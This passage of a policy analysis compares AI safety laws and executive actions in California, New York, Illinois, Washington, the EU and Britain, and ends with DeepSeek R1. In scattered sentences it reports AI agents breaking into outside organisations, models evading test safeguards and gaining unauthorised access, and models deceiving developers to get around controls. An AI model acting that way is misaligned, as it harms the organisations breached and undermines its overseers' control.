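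| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's percentage penalties applied only when a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model at the $100 million threshold, they came to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, they came to $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, whatever the model's size. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. One event could involve several violations, but the total would still be small for these companies.

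The two bills also define incidents differently. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably made critical harm more likely, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 mostly requires a report only after death, injury or catastrophic damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. An AI agent that broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone could therefore fall outside SB 53's reporting duty.

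SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by letting California's Attorney General sue a large developer that fails to comply with the framework it wrote. But the law does little to stop the developer from weakening that framework, which it can rewrite as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in the law obliged the company to keep it.

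SB 53 rates a 3 on the 0 to 5 scale. SB 1047 would have rated a 5 because it would have let the Attorney General ask a court to block a release that posed an unreasonable risk. If level 5 requires that an agency can block a model on its own authority, SB 1047 would have rated a 4 for its audit requirement.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions, handling sensitive data or working in a high-risk setting, and that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

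In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and he rejected the claim that the state had no role. He said a California-only approach might well be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress", but had to be based on evidence about where the technology was heading. Wiener replied that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions" from US policymakers, Legal Dive reported. Biden's order was still in force, but it required only reports from developers.

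Newsom's main objection fits poorly with SB 53, which he signed a year later. The law uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so it concentrates even more on the biggest companies. It also ignores the setting in which people use a model. One reasonable defense is that a crude threshold matters less when crossing it leads to paperwork instead of a possible ban. That defense implies that Newsom cared more about how burdensome the duties were than about which models a law covered.

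Industry pressure probably mattered too. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that SB 1047 became the top target of Silicon Valley lobbyists and made prominent California politicians nervous, including Nancy Pelosi. Newsom began his argument in the veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

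### The expert report

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how California should govern the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would publish information about their models and safety practices, and outsiders would be able to check it. The main tools were disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

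Bommasani and colleagues based the case for outside checks partly on history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which limited what consumers could know and led to expensive litigation. Energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally. Bommasani and colleagues did not claim that AI companies had the same motives, but they concluded that governments should rely on an industry's expertise only if someone independent can verify its claims. They also defended thresholds based on computing power as imperfect but often necessary, which gave Newsom some justification for accepting one.

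The report also lists changes since the veto, including the arrival of reasoning models such as o1 and o3 and Anthropic's adoption of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. On one test, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Bommasani and colleagues thought that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown even in the three months between their draft and the final version.

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature wrote that the expert report and testimony it received "reflect the advances in AI model capabilities". This is the best evidence that reasoning models influenced a law, though the policy response to them elsewhere was weak. More evidence of capability helped to justify SB 53, but the law was still far weaker than the bill that the same legislature had passed before o1 existed.

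### How the bill won support

SB 53 itself became weaker on its way through the legislature. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed the changes since its previous vote and said that they were meant "to address opposition concerns". Among them, legislators:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
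- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- replaced the Attorney General's power to update who is covered with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology;
- made assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of its models confidential.

The first change removed much of the verification from the "trust but verify" approach. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but they don't have to use any.

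The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The bill also gained an important new supporter in Anthropic, a frontier developer that had been cautious about SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) preferred disclosure to the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" and noted that SB 53 would formalise what it and many competitors already did. It also argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to disclose less. After the signing, Meta called the law a positive step, KQED reported.

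The amendments won over only part of the industry. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed. The amendments also removed more than Anthropic wanted. In its endorsement, the company asked for more detail about developers' tests and for regulators who could update the rules, but legislators had just removed the Attorney General's power to make some of those updates.

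Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to hold competing AI developers to the same rules. His office said the law codifies voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. On the scale, SB 53 turned a level-2 commitment into a level-3 duty but changed little about what a compliant company had to do.

### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as similar to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislative leaders agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

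Bommasani and colleagues mention annual audits as part of bills under discussion in New York and Illinois, but only Illinois enacted them, in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Mondaq, which republishes analyses by law firms, calls the law the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models.

| Measure | Decision | Takes effect | Strongest provision | Level |
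|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | Ban on releases that pose unreasonable risk | 0 in force; 5 as proposed |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026 | Published frameworks and incident reports | 3 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | January 2027 | Disclosure and incident reports | 3 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits | 4 from 2028 |
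| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Not coded | Certification of evaluators and registration of auditors | 2 |

Illinois passed SB 315 soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so the model's hacking ability may have helped the bill pass. The idea of audits can't have come from that announcement, since Illinois legislators were considering them a year earlier. The Illinois law doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit until 2028, more than three years after the veto of a bill that would have required audits from 2026.

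California's newest laws cover AI auditors. SB 813 creates a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405 creates one for registering AI auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both laws get the same level as an advisory body because they set standards for auditors but don't require developers to hire one. They could still make it easier to pass a requirement for audits later, because opponents would find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do them.

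### Federal attempts to override the states

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would let Congress undo these measures without any action by the state legislatures. Companies that operate nationally have a plausible reason to want it, since fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Even Anthropic, when it endorsed SB 53, said it would prefer a federal standard. The effect of preemption depends largely on whether Congress replaces the state rules with anything.

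The first major attempt at federal preemption, in 2025, offered little in return. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced a vote on removing it, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) attributes the result to worker and consumer advocates' argument that states would lose tools they were already using. The administration tried to include preemption in a second bill that year and failed again.

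President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel state laws, so this one relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and refer some of them to a new litigation task force at the Justice Department. It also told Commerce to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with such laws.

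The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. By about the middle of the year, well past the 90-day deadline, Commerce had not completed its evaluation, according to the National Law Review. A Federal Trade Commission policy statement and a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on disclosure had also stalled. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed the FCC's efforts, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order.

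Despite the threat, Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law half a year later. The order may still have made some legislators more cautious, but this would be hard to detect because bills that are never introduced leave no record.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in a discussion draft. It would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years. Development covers what a developer does before deployment, so states could still regulate how people use AI. They could also apply laws that cover every industry, such as consumer protection laws. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits every six months.

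The draft borrows heavily from SB 53, which it would partly suspend. Both apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and define catastrophic risk by a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The suspension appears to cover some of SB 53's duties, such as protecting the weights of unreleased models. It is less clear whether it covers the reports SB 53 requires when a model is released. SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it allows California to accept a federal incident-reporting system that is at least as strict as its own.

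Preemption does not have to weaken protection. As written, the draft would replace a level-3 law in California with a level-4 duty, and it would require more frequent audits than Illinois does. But critics of preemption warn that a federal standard can stop states from setting stricter rules in response to a new danger, even while Congress does nothing. The federal audits and the suspension would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

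The American Leadership in AI Act, a 2026 package of more than 20 earlier proposals, leaves preemption unresolved, while the House Republicans' SECURE Data Act, from the same year, would override much of state privacy law but contains no explicit AI provisions (National Law Review). Congress had made little progress on binding AI safeguards by September 2026, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

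### Whether states make up for federal inaction

California's officials say they are regulating AI because the federal government won't. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says that SB 53 fills a gap left by the federal government. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement also offers the law as a blueprint in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. If the officials' account is right, a forecast that considers only federal action will underestimate the American response, because states will make up for part of any federal retreat.

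The timing supports the account only partly, because federal inaction may explain why states legislate but not how strict their laws are. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the two most populous states with large Democratic majorities, California and New York, both enacted frontier laws that year. But California's legislature had passed its strictest bill while Biden's order was in force. After the revocation, legislators had more of a gap to fill but settled for less strict legislation.

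Industry acceptance better explains how strict SB 53 is. Legislators removed the provisions that companies disliked most, and the remaining duties resembled what leading developers already did. The changes to the RAISE Act fit this pattern. On this view, a state law mostly prevents companies from weakening their current practices, which has some value when competition pushes them to do so.

Illinois is harder to explain this way, because its audits go beyond what SB 53 requires. But what the industry will accept can change. By June 2026 a Republican congressman was proposing audits twice a year, and in September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent external auditors (Lau and colleagues). Illinois may have voted for audits only a few months before the industry was willing to accept them. Checking this would require knowing which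 developers opposed the audits before the vote, and how strongly.

Both explanations also rest on very few independent decisions. Newsom alone made the choice on SB 1047, SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405, and New York adjusted its law to match California's. Florida provides a different kind of evidence, because in 2026 it asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. This is much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. If the court agrees, Florida will have imposed a level-5 constraint that the industry never accepted, without needing a legislature to pass it.

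## The policy retreat of 2024 and 2025 in Washington, Europe and the summits

While California wrote SB 53, national governments and the EU were pulling back from AI regulation. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, the British government put off a frontier AI bill it had promised, and the EU later delayed part of its AI Act. Only Trump's revocation removed duties that already applied to frontier developers.

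### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it, in a general order that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order appears to have been 59th on the list, based on notes to the US Code reposted by CustomsMobile. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, and, according to Government Technology, experts had expected it before Trump took office.

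Trump signed a replacement three days later. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It fills less than two pages and places no duties on developers. It told officials to:

- review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy;
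- revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI within 60 days;
- write an action plan within 180 days.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) justified the change by calling Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and a threat to American technological leadership. In practice, frontier developers had to do fairly little under those requirements. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finished it.

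Trump kept one of Biden's AI orders for six months after revoking the one that required companies to report. Biden had signed it six days before leaving office to speed up the construction of AI infrastructure such as data centres, and Trump replaced it with his own order on data centres in July 2025. The different treatment of the two orders suggests that Trump's officials cared about what an order did as well as who had signed it.

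### The testing work that survived

The US AI Safety Institute also survived the repeal. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. But the institute's standards had always been voluntary, so the renaming didn't lift any requirements on developers.

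The action plan, *Winning the Race*, came out in July 2025. Most of its recommendations are for speeding up innovation, building more data centres and exporting American technology. Under the plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology was also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework.

However, the plan kept much of the work on dangerous capabilities. It asked the renamed center to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It also called for tests of Chinese models and for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Developers could legally refuse to take part, so this work rates a 2 on the 0 to 5 scale, the same as before. Washington had dropped the reporting requirement but kept the staff and tests, and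 the center handled the reviews when the government became worried again in 2026.

### How the EU came to regulate general-purpose models

The European Commission designed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and place strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. General-purpose models fitted this design badly because they have no single use. Some governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT. The joint position that member states adopted six days after ChatGPT's launch already included provisions on general-purpose AI but left the details for later.

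ChatGPT made this gap a central dispute. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for duties on the models themselves. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for them and proposed codes of conduct, partly out of concern for European developers. In December the negotiators agreed on two levels of duty. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it and summarise its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These extra duties rate a 4.

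The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), but the EU phased in the duties.

| Step for general-purpose models | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Political agreement on the rules | December 2023 | 12 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 |
| Duties apply to new models | August 2025 | 32 |
| The Commission can enforce them | August 2026 | 44 |

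The lag from trigger to enforcement was therefore three years and eight months. Models already on the market in August 2025 got two more years to comply. Capability grew greatly in the meantime, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released just as the duties began to apply. A response function with a fixed lag in months would not account for this growth, because much more new danger can arise in the same 44 months when progress is fast.

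A code of practice explains what the duties mean. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late. Developers don't have to sign it, but signing gives them a simple way to show that they comply. The safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, bring in outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal mainly affects how it must prove compliance.

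Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which raises the Act to a 5. Using this power against an American company could provoke a trade dispute with Washington, and it is too early to tell how willing the Commission will be to do so.

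### What Europe withdrew and delayed

The EU's clearest retreat was on liability. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The retreat was only partial, because a revised directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI.

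In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes its aims as reducing the regulatory burden and addressing implementation problems. The EU signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

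| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for hiring, credit or policing | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

These duties were first proposed in April 2021, so the lag for stand-alone systems will be more than six and a half years. The delay came partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and keeping the old date would have meant enforcing duties before anyone had settled their details. A government that wanted the rules to work might also have delayed them, though officials under less pressure to cut regulation might have sought a shorter delay.

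The Omnibus also strengthened some rules. It repealed nothing that already applied and raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The law also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

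None of this loosened the main duties on frontier developers. The rules that the EU postponed mostly concern particular uses, while its rules for the most capable models took effect on schedule in August 2025 and August 2026. Measured by its constraints on frontier developers, the EU became stricter throughout its supposed retreat. In September 2026, seven weeks after the Omnibus took effect, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for developers to pace frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

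### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024 and promised in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, to seek requirements for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". A draft bill was due by the end of 2024, but none appeared, and 20 months after the promise the government had not held a consultation either, according to *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly. The next King's Speech, in 2026, again contained no AI bill. It offered "sandboxing" powers, which let companies try out products under controlled conditions, as Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports.

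In February 2025 the UK government had also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test frontier models, but this still depended on the consent of the companies and, in practice, of Washington. The Trump administration at one point blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, and the institute had resumed its tests by October 2026.

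Rishi Sunak, who had founded the institute as prime minister, also seemed to change his mind. In November 2025 he said that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were cooperating well with the testers in London. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, treats this as a considerable softening. His position on legislation had changed less than that suggests, because he had already said in a 2023 speech on AI that Britain would not rush to regulate. By 2025 he was also an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, so his opinion is weaker evidence of how politicians in general had changed.

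The British government's position changed quickly in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations. AI minister Kanishka Narayan first said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said Narayan was overstating the law, since developers who copy material without a licence usually risk a civil lawsuit rather than a criminal charge.

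On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A week later the government proposed an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. Smith's critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reads the amendment as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their models and punish those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the narrower aim of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats.

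Even on Smith's reading, the amendment creates no constraint until Parliament passes the bill. On 18 November, a House of Commons committee still found ten gaps in Britain's protections, including no legal power to access models or halt a release and no mandatory incident reports (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The government had by then promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but testing was still voluntary.

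### From Bletchley to New Delhi and back

The international summits also changed their subject. The 2023 meeting at Bletchley was called the AI Safety Summit, the February 2025 meeting in Paris was the AI Action Summit, and the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi was the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors (Platformer). About 60 countries signed a statement there on inclusive and sustainable AI.

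The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, but for different reasons. The British government said it was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security, so Britain's refusal is poor evidence that the government had stopped caring about the risks. In New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that focused on access to AI and its economic benefits. It had nearly three times as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration, but gave little attention to catastrophic risk, which had been central at Bletchley.

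Safety returned in September 2026, at the United Nations. The president and prime minister of Finland and the prime minister of Norway, among others, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It cites AI systems that had evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Its requests are more specific than anything in the Bletchley declaration:

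- companies should accept mandatory tests before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access;
- governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when models cross capability thresholds.

According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the call does not define those thresholds or create the institution or the tests. Signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission had endorsed it at its launch. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Only 10 of the 20 countries had signed at Bletchley, so the coalition had changed in membership as well as size. No country that had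 hosted an AI summit was among the 20. The governments making the strongest requests mostly had no frontier developers of their own, so they would bear little of the cost but also had little direct power over the companies.

### Where constraints on developers fell

| Measure | What happened | Level in 2024 | Level in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 3 | 0 |
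| US testing institute | Renamed June 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Applied from 2025, enforceable from 2026 | 0 | 5 |
| EU liability directive | Proposal withdrawn in 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| UK frontier AI bill | Promised in 2024, never introduced | 0 | 0 |
| UK testing institute | Renamed February 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| Summit declarations | Turned from safety to economic benefits | 1 | 1 |

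Only the American order fell on the scale. The other losses were measures that people had expected but that were never adopted. They still matter for a forecast, because someone in July 2024 could reasonably have predicted a British law within two years. But decay, meaning a response losing strength after its peak, describes what happened in Washington much better than in London or Brussels.

### Fading attention

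One possible cause is that people lost interest. The American economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in 1972, in an essay on environmental policy. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem that the public hardly notices.
2. A dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay.
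4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or frightened.
5. The issue receives little attention, but the institutions created for it keep working, and interest can return.

General attention to AI did not decline in the same way. Congress heard from more witnesses on AI in 2025 than in earlier years, states introduced almost twice as many bills as in 2024, and public concern remained well above its 2021 level. Attention to catastrophic risk may have declined, but the search data discussed earlier suggest that most voters never paid it much attention, even in 2023. A loss of public interest in that risk is therefore unlikely to have caused the retreat.

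The cycle works better as a description of politicians and officials, who discussed catastrophe at Bletchley and investment in Paris. But this change of agenda is part of the retreat that fading attention is supposed to explain, so using it as evidence that attention had faded is circular. An independent measure, such as how often ministers mentioned catastrophic risk before each decision, would avoid this problem.

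Two of Downs's stages fit the record. European opposition to the high-risk duties grew as the deadline approached and companies worked out what compliance would involve, much as in stage 3. The testing institutes outlasted the enthusiasm that led to their creation and became useful when interest returned in 2026, as in stage 5.

### New governments

The election is the easier explanation for the American repeal. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, and he did so on his first day in office as part of a mass cancellation of Biden's orders. If the Democrats had won, the order would probably have lasted longer.

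In Britain, the incoming Labour government promised binding rules that its Conservative predecessor had avoided, but failed to introduce them. A forecaster who relied on party positions would have wrongly predicted stricter AI rules in Britain after July 2024. In the EU, the elections of June 2024 moved the Parliament to the right, which made it easier to pass the Omnibus. But von der Leyen stayed in office, and she proposed to delay the AI Act even though her own Commission had proposed it.

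Britain and the EU are imperfect controls for the effect of the American election, because both held elections of their own in 2024. Both also had to deal with the new administration in Washington, which objected to foreign rules for American technology companies. Some of the policy change in London and Brussels could therefore be an indirect effect of Trump's victory, so the three retreats may not be fully independent cases.

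### Economic competition

Competition explains the shared policy retreat better than the elections do, because the American, EU and British governments all said they wanted growth and feared falling behind. Trump's replacement order made dominance in AI the goal, the EU wanted to reduce burdens on business, and Britain offered companies room to experiment.

Competition explains the timing less well, because governments were already competing over AI in 2023, when they adopted their strictest measures. Something must have made them worry about competition more. In Europe, it may have been the September 2024 report in which Mario Draghi argued that the EU was falling behind economically, partly because of regulation. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 can't have prompted the American repeal, since it came out on the same day and Trump had promised the repeal months earlier.

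The measures that survived give some further support to this explanation. Washington removed reporting duties but kept tests of security risks, which also help it compete with China. The EU delayed rules that would have burdened thousands of European businesses and kept rules that fall mainly on a few American developers. But there is a simpler explanation for the EU's choice. The duties on general-purpose models already applied when it passed the Omnibus, and legislators usually find it easier to postpone a future duty than to cancel a current one.

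There is limited evidence on whether regulation reduces a country's access to AI. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU, compared with the United States. The figure for Britain, which has no AI Act, was 7%. If the comparison is sound, most of the European delay has causes other than the Act. Politicians may still respond to the fear of losing access, however large the actual loss is.

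A plausible account combines the last two explanations. Competition made governments less willing to constrain developers, and the American election turned this reluctance into an abrupt repeal. In the response function, receptiveness (P) fell in all three places, but the persistence of the existing response (ρ) collapsed only in the United States, where one person could cancel that response.

### Whether statutes last longer than orders

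Legislation proved harder to undo than an executive order. Trump ended Biden's order in one day, while the EU took 250 days from proposal to entry into force to postpone part of the AI Act, and needed the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states. Reopening the law also let legislators add two bans. The EU removed no part of the Act that already applied, and California's SB 53 has so far survived attempts at federal preemption.

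This is weak evidence that passing a measure as a statute makes it last longer. Legislatures tend to pass statutes only where support is broad, and the same support would help a measure survive in any form. There is also only one repealed order to compare the statutes with. The two testing institutes survived even though neither was created by statute. They place no burden on companies that don't want one, and governments of both parties in each country found their expertise useful. How much a measure burdens its opponents may matter as much as its legal form.

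More durable rules also take longer to take effect. The reporting duties in Biden's order were due to begin in January 2024, about 14 months after ChatGPT's release, and ended about a year later. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models became enforceable 44 months after the release. Over the first five years after ChatGPT, the order will have provided about 12 months of binding duties and the Act, if it survives unchanged, about 16 months of enforceable ones. Over ten years, the order's total would still be 12 months, while the Act's would be 76.

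A forecaster who expects the greatest danger within two or three years of a warning should therefore give a lot of weight to executive action, even though it is fragile. Statutes matter more if the danger comes later, or if legislators already have a suitable bill in progress when the warning arrives. The EU had such a bill in 2022, and Britain tried to use its cyber security bill in the same way in October 2026.

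## DeepSeek R1 and policy driven by competition with China

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Western governments reacted within days, mostly out of concern about spying, personal data and losing a technological lead. They showed little concern about what people might do with a powerful model that nobody could withdraw.

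### What DeepSeek released

R1 builds on V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1 to reason by trial and error. The model writes 16 answers to a mathematics or programming question, and software checks which are right. Training then favours answers according to how many standard deviations they score above the group's average. If four answers are right and score 1, and twelve are wrong and score 0, each right answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, so a rare success has a large effect. An early version trained only in this way rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students. The final R1, which DeepSeek also trained to write more readably, scored 79.8%.

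R1 matched or beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests, so it added little to what the best models could already do. But o1 was available only through OpenAI, while DeepSeek published R1's weights. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported 10.9 million downloads of them from the platform Hugging Face by September 2025. A government can ban DeepSeek's app but has no practical way to get those copies back.

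### What the $6 million left out

News reports said that DeepSeek had built its model for under $6 million. That figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, not R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek did not disclose the extra cost of training R1, which it put at $294,000, until September 2025.

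*DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. These are outside estimates, and DeepSeek shares the machines with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The $1.6 billion is also the price of machines used for every training run, which is different from the rent for a single run. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on another open model, avoids giving a single dollar figure for similar reasons. Its developers had to repeat parts of the training to find good settings, and they lost several days to an unstable computing cluster.

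DeepSeek still seems to have become much more efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, and used better chips, but performed about as well as V3 or worse. The paper acknowledges that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

### The market reaction

On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, the chip maker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, a fall of nearly 17%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, citing Forbes, reports that no company had ever lost more in a day. Shares in electricity companies that had profited from plans for data centres fell even further. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that Constellation Energy's shares dropped 20% and Vistra's more than a quarter.

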